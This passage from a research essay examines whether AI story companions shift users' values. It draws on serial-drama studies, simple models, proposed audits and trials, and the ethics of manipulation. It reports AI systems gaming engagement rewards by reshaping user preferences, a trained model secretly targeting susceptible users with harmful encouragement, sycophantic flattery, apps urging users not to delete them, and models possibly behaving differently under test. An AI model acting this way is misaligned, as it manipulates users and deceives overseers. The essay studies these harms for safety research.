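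Another participant's experience shows how little a character description can predict about a companion's effect on the user. Her companion had been created by another user, who based him on a possessive man in a novel she didn't know. His description would place him among the obsessive characters in the Character.AI study, but she said the relationship had taught her to watch out for possessive men. He was also a multimillionaire with a sports car and a mansion. She took his wealth as a standard, and said it had made her think for a while that such men were easy to find.

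By the definitions used for drama, most of these are changes in attitudes and expectations about partners. Some accounts describe values that became clearer without changing direction. One of Eom and Renner's participants credited the AI with "sharpening my world views", because it helped him put his feelings about identity and ethics into words. Others needed their companion less over time, and one deleted a therapeutic chatbot after six months of daily use because she felt able to manage without it. Eom and Renner state that retrospective accounts can't establish how the companions affected people.

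Researchers can avoid some of the problems of memory by questioning people while they are using companions. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, built a platform with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI and recruited 102 people who already used such services. The participants chatted every day for a week, reporting their mood as they did, and then stopped for a week. Those who started out depressed, lonely or anxious felt better while they were chatting, but their moods were less stable, and in some cases their depressive symptoms were worse after the week without chatting. Because everyone in the study chatted, it can't separate the effect of the characters, or of losing them, from the ups and downs that people with these problems would have had anyway.

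## Whether findings on broadcast drama apply to personal AI stories

Users' own accounts can't establish what AI companions do to them, and none of the experiments tested months of AI storytelling. To predict its effects, we therefore have to reason largely from serial drama. The argument has four premises:

1. Serial dramas changed what their audiences thought and did.
2. They did so through features that AI stories share, such as characters people care about and months of exposure.
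3. The stories that different users get push in roughly the same direction.
4. The changes extend to values.

If all four are true, AI story companions will shift the values of their users as a group.

The first premise is the safest, although the effects are modest. Globo's signal lowered births by about a seventh of a child per woman. Rahmani and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.112 standard deviations in field experiments, with an interval that includes zero.

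The fourth premise is the weakest. The drama research hardly ever measured values, so it can't support a conclusion about them, however closely AI stories resemble dramas. Without that premise, the argument still predicts changes in attitudes and behaviour on the subjects a story portrays. The third premise matters only for conclusions about users as a group. If stories push people in different directions, many users could change while the average stays the same.

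### Millions of plots that resemble one another

Globo's viewers all saw the same childless heroines. With private AI stories, a large family may flourish in one user's story and fall apart in another's. These effects partly cancel out, so the overall shift in average opinion should be smaller than with broadcast drama.

But the plots vary less than you might expect from the number of users. Thennal D K and Hatzel took a story and two others written from the same prompt, and used software to choose which of the two had the more similar narrative. When the first story and one of the candidates came from the same LLM, the software chose that candidate 80 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the larger models. When people had written the first story and one of the candidates, it chose the human candidate only 31 per cent of the time, so a person's story usually resembled an LLM's version more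 than another person's. The software agreed with human judges about 82 per cent of the time in a sample of 100.

Users of AI story companions are unlikely to notice how much AI stories resemble one another, because they mostly read their own. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that the same combinations of plot elements recur within one LLM's output and across different LLMs, but that a single story can seem original to someone who hasn't read many others.

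Stories with similar plots can carry different values, since a hero can triumph alone or with her whole village behind her. The best evidence that different AI models shift values in the same direction comes from conversation. Rahman and colleagues found that three companies' models all moved people's priorities towards personal goals, though the shift had nearly disappeared by the next task. The third premise is therefore plausible for stories, but nobody has established it.

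### No neighbours and no fixed script

A private story cannot create the common knowledge that seemed to help in Arias's experiment in Quialana. We should therefore expect AI stories to do less than a broadcast when people need their neighbours' support, for instance to report a violent husband. The difference should matter less for something a person can do alone, such as getting tested for HIV, which *MTV Shuga* encouraged.

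Isolation can also make a story more persuasive. Neighbours can talk a listener out of a drama's message as well as into it, and a user alone with her AI companion doesn't hear their objections.

The flexible script probably weakens the lesson. In the Sudanese drama, Awatif's pregnancies damage her health whether or not the listener likes it. A companion user who dislikes a consequence can rewrite it, which undermines the mechanism that Sabido took from Bandura. The user also chooses the premise, so someone who wants six children can write about a happy family of eight and never meet a character like Awatif.

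The same flexibility lets a system fit the story to the user, but the evidence that this makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Tailored to you* cites research in which matching political arguments to a person's background or opinions had only a small effect, and other research in which messages matched to personality were more influential. In its own trial, participants talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close they felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

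If repetition matters most, AI companions have at least the advantage of more hours of use. But a Sabido serial returns to the same few problems for months, and a user who keeps changing plots may spend fewer hours on any one subject than the serial's audience does.

### A character who replies

A character seems to influence people more when they have some control over it. In experiments with simple online stories, Dillman Carpentier, Rogers and Barnard let some people make a character's choices. These people felt more connected to the character, and this connection made them more likely to take part in a charitable act that suited the character, even though they had not practised it in the story. The effect appeared after both happy and unfortunate endings, so people were probably not just copying behaviour they had seen rewarded. Role-play gives users at least this much control over their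 own character, which is a reason to expect it to have larger effects than a broadcast.

The influence of the other character, who replies to the user, is harder to assess. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. They argue that experiments with a single exchange may therefore underestimate how much an AI can persuade someone over a long relationship. Their evidence on advice comes from relationships between people, but some of it probably applies to relationships with AI.

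On the other hand, Slater and Rouner see an advantage in drama because it gives the audience nobody to argue with, and a character who replies lacks that advantage. If Marta, the fictional midwife, recommends stopping at two children, the user can argue back. She might have more influence if she had two children herself and never mentioned it as advice.

### Larger or smaller effects than a broadcast

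One argument that AI stories will change people more than dramas did is that these features can work together. A broadcaster has half an hour to give everybody the same message and doesn't know how a particular listener has reacted. A companion can learn why a user wants six children, respond to that reason, drop the subject when she becomes irritated and return to it a week later, all through a character she is fond of. Teng and colleagues found that even without a story or a relationship, five minutes with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral ratings, and the difference was still present two weeks later.

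The argument against this scenario is that it requires the story to have a direction, and a story that follows the user's wishes may have none except her own. She picks the character, steers the plot and discards the replies she dislikes, so the story mostly reflects her own outlook. Most adults also already have experience of and opinions on the subjects of these stories, such as love and family. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a personalized story had almost no effect on attitudes to science funding among people who already knew the subject. When Velez and colleagues hid political persuasion in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations.

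I find the second case more convincing for ordinary role-play, in which nobody has told the model what to promote and the user edits freely. The average shift there is likely to be smaller than the one a well-made serial produces. If a developer tells the companion what to promote, the first case becomes much stronger, at least for attitudes to particular issues. Individual users could still change even if the average shift were small.

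### A common push and a private push

A simple model separates the two kinds of change. Suppose that users' views on some question follow a bell curve with an SD of 1, and that half of them agree with a statement. After months of stories, each user's view is

new view = old view + common push + private push.

The common push is the same for everybody. The private push differs from user to user and averages zero.

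Suppose the only effect is a common push that moves everyone's view towards agreement by 0.112 SD, the estimate from the field experiments with dramas. Everyone who was less than 0.112 SD short of agreement would then agree, which would raise agreement from 50 to about 54.5 per cent, or by 45,000 people in every million. The estimate's margin of error runs from −0.080 to 0.303 SD, so agreement could end up anywhere from 46.8 to 61.9 per cent.

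**Private pushes only.** Now let the private pushes have a spread (an SD) of 0.3 and no relation to people's starting views. They widen the curve to an SD of

√(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044.

The average does not move, and half of the users still agree. But the standard deviation (SD) is now 1.044 times as large, so a view that was 2 SDs from the average is now 2 / 1.044 = 1.92 SDs away. The share of users beyond that point rises from 2.3 to about 2.8 per cent on each side, or about 5,000 more people per million.

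| | Agree | More than 2 SD above the old average | More than 2 SD below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stories | 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Common push of 0.112 SD | 54.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Private pushes with a spread of 0.3 SD | 50% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both | 54.3% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The private pushes also change more minds than the table suggests. About 9 per cent of users end up on the other side of the question, twice as many as with the common push. Because equal numbers cross in each direction, a poll would show no overall change.

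These results depend on several assumptions. The 0.112 is an average for dramas across attitudes, behaviour and other outcomes. Using it for AI stories assumes that the disputed analogy with dramas holds, and using it for values requires a further assumption. The 0.3 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the spread. The model also assumes that the effects on users follow a bell curve and last, and that users do not influence one another.

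The least realistic assumption is probably that private pushes are unrelated to what people already think. If stories reinforce existing views, they push people in the direction they already lean, and push those with stronger views further. If everyone ends up 30 per cent further from the average than before, the pushes still have a spread of 0.3 SD, but the SD of views rises to 1.3 times its original value. The share of people beyond 2 of the original SDs rises to 6.2 per cent on each side, although nobody has changed sides. A story that only reinforces existing views could therefore leave more people with extreme views than one that pushes people at random.

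### How training can change what users want

AI stories can push users in the same direction even if no author planned it. Developers often train a model, or select its replies, to score well on a measure that depends on users, such as chat length or the number of thumbs-up ratings. If the replies can change what a user likes, the system can raise its score either by giving her what she already wants or by making her easier to please.

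Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. The standard approach represents a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, a rule that gives a score to everything the AI does. They instead let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can alter. A system that maximizes engagement over H steps then maximizes

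R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(a_H; θ_H),

where each term is the score for an action, a, given by the person as she is at that moment. Nothing in the sum discourages the system from changing θ.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores every further exposure at +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. A system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change if the average score after it is higher than any average possible without it.

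A companion could face the same trade-off. Suppose a user spends 20 minutes a day on gentle domestic plots. If the stories turn towards a jealous lover, she spends only 10 minutes a day for the first week, but then comes to like them and spends 40. The change reduces her use by 70 minutes over the first week but raises it from 600 minutes to 990 over 30 days. A company that chose stories by 30-day use could therefore favour the change even if nobody there had an opinion about jealousy.

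Judging the system over a shorter period would remove that incentive but could create another. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but damages trust later, so only judging the system over a longer period would discourage it. Another option is to score everything by the user's original preferences, but this can lock them in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when training began. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either could reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system's only acceptable choice was often to do nothing.

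The theory shows that an incentive exists, but not that models trained with real methods learn to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small LLM, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and some gave it good ratings for encouraging them to give in. Almost all of the model's answers were acceptable at first, but it learned to give harmful ones within a few rounds of training.

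When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from clues about their character and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training data did not help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change.

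In the model above, this would be a large private push on a few people. If 2 per cent of users moved by a full SD and the rest not at all, the average would change by only 0.02 SD. But the users in this experiment were other LLMs, and Williams and colleagues designed their ratings to be exploitable. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it or whether it would change their preferences.

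### Evidence from deployed systems

Companion companies optimize for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion platform, trained a second model to predict from users' behaviour which replies would keep them engaged. The chatbot produced several possible replies, and the software rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent. The method changed users' behaviour, but they may have stayed longer because the stories had improved, because their tastes had changed, or both.

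The commercial incentive remains. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that AI companions encourage users to keep chatting and that platforms are developing ways to charge for it, such as limits on dialogue. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences, raising its short-term score but harming the user's well-being. They cite Replika chatbots that urged users not to delete the app. They worry most about cases that neither the system nor the user intends, because there is no obvious manipulator to guard against.

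User feedback probably also helped to make a widely used model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, in the company's words, went as far as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The episode shows that a model can change in ways its developer did not intend while the usual measures look good. It provides no evidence about whether users' values changed in those few days.

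For evidence of a change in users, we have to turn to a system that selects posts rather than writing stories. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. The shift in views is almost the same size as the average effect of drama in field studies. A feed that differs for every user can therefore still move users' views in the same direction on average.

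The experiment does not show that optimizing for engagement caused that push. The algorithm favoured posts with many more likes, but it also favoured conservative posts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off, and turning X's algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions either. A possible explanation is that users still see posts from accounts they followed while the algorithm was on. In the X experiment, people switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists.

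The feed did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. Neither is a value in Schwartz's sense, but both are more settled than an opinion about the news. This fits the drama research, where the clearest effects concern particular issues. A companion's saved characters and memories might preserve an early influence, as a list of followed accounts does, though a user who tires of Marta can delete her and start again.

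## How to measure whether a story system shifts values

Nobody has measured which values the stories on a companion service favour, or how much they change its users' values. A developer could find out by coding the stories for the values they favour, running the system with simulated users, analysing real conversations, or randomly assigning consenting users to different versions. Only the randomized trial measures users' values directly. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, so it makes sense to use the others to decide what the trial should test.

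### Coding the stories

Auditors begin by sampling stories from users who have agreed to take part. They should give more weight to stories that people spend longer on. For each main character, they record traits and choices, such as violence or number of children, and what happens to the character as a result. Two people code each story separately, without knowing which version of the system wrote it.

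Auditors can measure which choices the plots reward by comparing how often characters succeed after each one. Suppose that 120 of the lovers in a sample use threats and 280 do not. If 66 of those who use threats (55 per cent) win the partner they want, compared with 98 of the others (35 per cent), the success rate is 20 percentage points higher for lovers who use threats. Auditors can also compare the fictional world with the real one, for instance by comparing the share of heroines who have no children with the share among real women of the same age. The two results can differ, because a world in which every family is rich is unrealistic, but the wealth isn't a reward for any particular choice.

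In role-play the user writes part of the plot, so auditors also need to record who introduced each consequence. If the threatening lover's success was the user's idea, it is evidence about her taste, not about the system. The replies she discarded show what the LLM offered before she edited the story. The nearest precedent is Kieserman and colleagues' analysis of 2,468 Character.AI descriptions, but they coded what creators wrote in advance, not the chats that followed.

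An LLM can code far more stories than people can, provided that its coding agrees with theirs. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had experts check an LLM's verdicts on whether an AI had behaved well. The experts' majority view matched the LLM's in 83.3 per cent of cases. If chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, kappa is

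(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is good enough to compare two versions of a system across thousands of stories, but not to judge a single story.

The main weakness of coding is that it describes the text, not the reader. Someone can enjoy a gangster's triumph without approving of gangsters. Many role-plays also never reach an ending, so auditors have to decide when a consequence counts as final.

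### Simulated users who differ in one trait

A developer might also want to test whether the system tells different stories to different people. Auditors write two user profiles that are identical except for one trait. Both might describe a 30-year-old teacher who likes historical romance, but only one mentions that she is lonely. A second LLM plays each user in many long stories, with breaks between sessions so that the companion has to rely on its saved memory, as it would in real use. Coders then compare the plots.

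An LLM's replies vary, so if each profile gets only one story, any difference between them could be due to chance. Suppose the possessive lover succeeds in 60 per cent of the lonely user's stories and 40 per cent of the other user's. With 50 stories each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 39 percentage points. With 200 each, it narrows to between 10 and 30.

The LLM playing the user can also create a difference by itself. For example, when playing a lonely woman, it may ask for a possessive lover, and the companion would only be following that request. Auditors can check for this by repeating the test with a different LLM as the user, or by sending identical messages from both users so that only the saved profile differs.

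ImpactBench includes something close to such a comparison. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using matched teenage and adult versions of each scenario. Both versions had the same goals, but the researchers adapted other details to the user's age, so any difference can't be attributed to age alone.

For *CompanionSafe*, which focuses on companions, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 simulated users from 23 attributes, such as age, mood and financial situation, and gave each one a suitable character to talk to. The simulated user tried to draw the character into one of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including manipulation, control and infidelity. Averaged over ten models, the character behaved harmfully in 9.8 per cent of single-exchange conversations and 28.1 per cent of seven-exchange ones. In 84 per cent of the seven-exchange conversations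 that included harmful behaviour, it began after the first reply.

Testing only a companion's first reply would therefore miss most of these failures. The percentages don't show how often real users encounter them, because the simulated users had instructions to apply pressure, and a longer conversation gave them more chances. Liao and colleagues also simulated the users with the LLM that had provoked the most failures. Because every user got a different character, the study cannot isolate the effect of one trait, which would require keeping the character the same.

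Seven exchanges are also very few for a story. The chat sessions that Character.AI users donated to researchers averaged about 100 messages, and some users continue a plot for months.

### Analysing real conversations

Real conversations avoid the artificiality of simulated ones, but they are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses to have an AI find patterns across millions of chats without staff reading them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this tool to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

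Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers a user if it leads her to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. A user's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a user repeatedly asks the AI who is in the right and accepts whatever it answers.

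The analysis had four stages:

1. A small LLM screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233, or 7.35 per cent.
2. A larger LLM rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of disempowerment potential. It also rated circumstances that might increase the risk, such as emotional attachment to the AI.
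3. The larger LLM wrote a short description of what the user and the AI had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and an LLM summarized each group without quoting anyone at length.

| What was affected | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
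| Actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In conversations involving value judgements, the AI most often gave a verdict on someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic".

The method found no distorted value judgements, but this is not reassuring, because it counts a distorted judgement only if the user recognizes it and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had gradually changed would have no reason to complain, because her new judgements would seem right to her.

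The ratings are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues compared them with one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The LLM gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale an LLM that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe". The screening stage also missed about 12 per cent of the conversations rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

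A companion service would have to adapt this method. The instructions for rating false beliefs exclude role-play that the user knowingly entered. That makes sense for an assistant, because a character who claims to be a ghost is not deceiving anyone, but it would exclude nearly everything on a story platform. Raters would instead have to judge what the story rewards and whether the user applies it to her own life. The service would also need permission to link each user's conversations over time. Sharma and colleagues rated every conversation separately, so they could not have seen a change that took months.

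User satisfaction can't replace such an analysis. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the rest.

### Randomizing consenting users

To find out whether the stories change values, the developer gives consenting users a questionnaire such as the PVQ-RR, then randomly assigns them to different versions of the system. Users retake the questionnaire after several weeks of ordinary use and again some weeks later, because the shift that Rahman and colleagues found after a single conversation had almost disappeared by the next task.

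The versions should differ in one feature that the other audits have flagged, such as how often possessive lovers succeed. If both versions push users in the same direction, comparing them will not reveal it, so the trial also needs a group that spends the time on something else, such as word games or ordinary novels.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial shows that such studies are feasible. It had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring of participants' welfare, and 89 per cent of participants completed the four weeks. Researchers outside the companies can run these studies too. Deng and colleagues could not use Character.AI, but 91 per cent of their participants said the researchers' own platform performed at least as well as expected.

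The number of people needed depends on the smallest shift the developer wants to detect. By convention, a trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power), and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. With two equal groups, the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in SD, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

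Measuring values beforehand considerably reduces the number of participants needed. People's values differ widely before they read anything, which makes a small shift hard to see. If answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, that is 0.51, or about half. The last column of the table allows for 11 per cent of people dropping out, the rate in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

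| Smallest effect to detect | People per group | With a baseline measure (r = 0.7) | Recruits per group, allowing for dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 SD | 100 | 50 | 56 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 900 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 3,200 | 3,600 |

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption that the developer should check in a pilot. Short questionnaires are less consistent than long ones, and at a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would require about 1,180 people per group instead of 800. Testing each of Schwartz's four groups of values separately also gives up to a 19 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Bringing that back to 5 per cent with a stricter threshold requires about 40 per cent more people.

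If users are evenly split on a question, an effect of 0.05 SD would raise agreement from 50 to 52 per cent, or by 20,000 people in every million. A trial with two groups of 3,600 would involve about one in 2,800 of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users. A large company has enough users for such a trial, but most university teams would struggle to recruit that many people. Even Kirk and colleagues' trial of 2,028 people, if its five groups were equal in size, could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.15 SD between its warm and cold versions, or 0.1 SD with a good baseline measure.

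A trial that finds no significant effect may still have missed a real one. With 800 people per group and the baseline measure, the margin of error is about ±0.07 SD, so even an estimate of zero would be consistent with a shift larger than 0.05 SD. The developer should state in advance how large a shift it would tolerate, and report whether the results rule out anything larger.

### Existing tests of manipulation and companion behaviour

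The largest test with human participants is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, as opposed to persuasion by facts and arguments.

Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers always gave the AI a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the riskier fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, while in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their view again and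 decided whether to act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

In the policy experiments, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views or acted on them. People changed their views less in conversations where the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged a group of people. These are only correlations. The AI may have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting.

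The results show that coding alone can mislead, because a count of suspicious passages can triple without a matching change in the audience. Presumably the audience can also change without any suspicious passages. The distinction between suspicious passages and their effects also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, so results from one subject did not reliably predict results from another. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing.

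Several smaller tests cover companions but not their effects on people. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) uses 100 prompts with one exchange each, 90 of them about risks such as manipulative engagement and unethical role-play. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested a single platform with simulated users. It found that harm came less from hostility than from unqualified sympathy, which made dangerous beliefs seem normal. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests whether LLMs can label excerpts from companion chats as safe or unsafe and name the harm.

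| Test | Who talks to the AI | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people | At least five exchanges | Manipulative tactics; changes in views and actions on one issue |
| Liao and colleagues | Simulated users | One to seven exchanges | 13 kinds of harmful behaviour |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Simulated users | Six exchanges | 809 helpful or harmful behaviours |
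| *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* | Nobody; fixed prompts | One exchange | Replies to five kinds of risky request |

None of these tests covers long fiction or measures values. Making them longer would not be enough, because they were designed for a speaker who addresses the user directly. A list of manipulative tactics that includes appeals to fear and guilt would flag most thrillers and much of Dostoevsky, but miss a gentle domestic story in which, month after month, every ambitious woman ends up alone.

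### Objections and replies

**Asking about values can change them.** Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that people's priorities can shift just because they are asked to reflect on them. In a randomized trial this affects every group equally, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. The questionnaire would still be a problem if it made people notice, and resist, the values in the stories. The developer can check for this by leaving some randomly chosen users out of the first questionnaire. If the stories affect these users as much as everyone else, the questionnaire did not change the stories' effect. These users provide less precise estimates, so they should be a minority.

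**Simulated users don't behave like people.** Akbulut and colleagues found that their AI used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* accepts that its invented users cannot capture lived experience, but defends them as suitable for stress tests. I think that's right, because simulations can show, before any lonely user is exposed to a system, that it is capable of treating lonely users differently. Auditors need real conversations to estimate how often this happens.

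**A model may behave differently if a conversation looks like a test.** Liao and colleagues gave the companion only its character description and the conversation, without revealing which harm they were testing for. This prevents the model from inferring the desired response from its instructions, but it may still recognize a contrived conversation. Auditors can make the test more realistic by starting from stories that users have donated. They can then compare the test's plots with those in ordinary use. If possessive lovers succeed far more often in stories with real users than in the tests, the tests are not reliable, whatever the reason. Trials and analyses of real conversations are less affected by this problem because the model is talking to actual users.

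**An average can hide opposite shifts.** If the system pushes different users' values in opposite directions and the shifts cancel out, the trial's main result will be zero. But the answers of people who used the system should be more spread out than those of the comparison group, and the developer can test for that. Rahman and colleagues, for example, analysed the direction and the spread of people's values separately, and found no sign that talking to an AI had made their priorities more alike.

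The spread of shifts across people is harder to measure than the average shift. If people's first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers leaves a variance (the square of the SD) of 0.51. Pushes that differ from person to person with a spread of 0.3 SD would add 0.3², or 0.09, raising the variance to 0.60. If the answers follow a bell curve, detecting that increase takes about 1,200 people per group, 50% more than detecting an average shift of 0.1 SD.

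Neither measure would reveal a large effect on very few people. If 2 per cent of users changed by a full SD, the average would move by only 0.02 SD, and detecting that would take almost 40,000 people per group, or 20,000 with the baseline measure. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users suggests that such effects are a realistic danger. A developer is more likely to find them by giving simulated users the trait that makes these people susceptible, or by searching real conversations for the most severe cases.

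## Limits on stories that shift values

People who make entertainment-education have argued for decades about whether anyone should object to a shift in values, a question that measuring the shift does not settle. Brown and Singhal (1993), in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Prosocial Messages Through the Popular Media*, ask whether it is right to influence a society systematically, who should decide what is good for it, whether campaigns may aim at one group and leave out others, whether countries should export their values, and whether the unintended effects are worth risking.

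### Who decides what counts as a good change

Brown and Singhal call a message "prosocial" if it depicts what most members of a society consider desirable. The Indian serial *Hum Log* ("We People") shows how awkward that definition can be. The government produced it partly to raise the status of women. Bhagwanti, the mother, always put others first and suffered for it, and the producers meant viewers to conclude that women deserved better. Instead, 80 per cent of the women who watched chose her as a positive role model, and many men wrote in to say India needed more women like her. If most Indians admired a self-sacrificing wife, the producers' message was antisocial by Brown and Singhal's definition.

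Sabido took his moral framework from the constitution, the law and treaties, and he consulted the Church. These sources give a scriptwriter better authority than her own opinion, but this method works only where the law is reasonably settled and people accept it. Abortion law in the United States was neither settled nor generally accepted in 1985, when an episode of *Cagney & Lacey* showed protesters picketing a clinic. Opponents of abortion considered the episode prosocial, while supporters of abortion rights complained.

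Brown and Singhal don't trust governments to decide, because of the history of propaganda, and they don't trust producers much more. American daytime soaps of the period were full of sex between characters who weren't married to each other, and almost no characters became pregnant or caught an infection. They conclude that communities have to decide through public debate.

That remedy depends on people having seen the same programme. Indians could argue about Bhagwanti because millions of them had watched her. Nobody else has read what Marta, the fictional midwife, told one user last night, so neighbours, newspapers and bishops can't object to it. A company could restore part of the debate by publishing what its audits find about the choices its plots reward, but the public would then be debating a statistic rather than a story they had all followed.

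### "Every story has values anyway"

Brown and Singhal give the usual defence of entertainment-education, which is that value-free entertainment is implausible. They argue that if we banned every film and programme with persuasive influence, there would be little left to watch. They see nothing unethical in trying to change people for the better, since the media already change them.

The Brazilian evidence supports the factual part of this argument. TV Globo's writers had no policy on family size, and births fell anyway. An AI storyteller built without a values grid isn't neutral either, because its training data and later training still influence which characters prosper.

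Developers can't avoid influencing people, but this defence doesn't show that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. The influences of a hundred novelists with different outlooks partly cancel out, whereas one paragraph of hidden instructions can tilt millions of stories the same way. The defence also covers only what is in a story, not what the audience should know about it. Parents can't help passing on values to their children, but we would still think badly of a parent who took money from a cereal company to do it.

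### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. If this definition were applied strictly, nearly all fiction would count as manipulation, since an absorbed reader thinks of fewer objections. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, raises a similar difficulty. It lists "selective emphasis" among the ways an AI might wrongly steer someone (OpenAI, 2025), but every plot emphasizes some things and omits others.

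A more useful test is whether a story would still influence the user if she knew what it was meant to change, who wanted the change and how the plot was supposed to bring it about. If she wouldn't mind and would keep reading, the story was probably persuading her. If it works only while she doesn't know, or if it relies on a weakness she would want protected, such as her fear of being abandoned, it is manipulating her. The test is not exact, since people are poor judges of what influences them, but it distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in most of the cases that matter.

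A man who wants to walk more signs up for a serial about someone who takes up walking. He knows the purpose and shares it, so this is persuasion even if he gets carried away by the plot. It can still go wrong if the writers exaggerate the danger of sitting still, or if the stories also teach him that people who stay fat deserve contempt, which he didn't agree to when he signed up.

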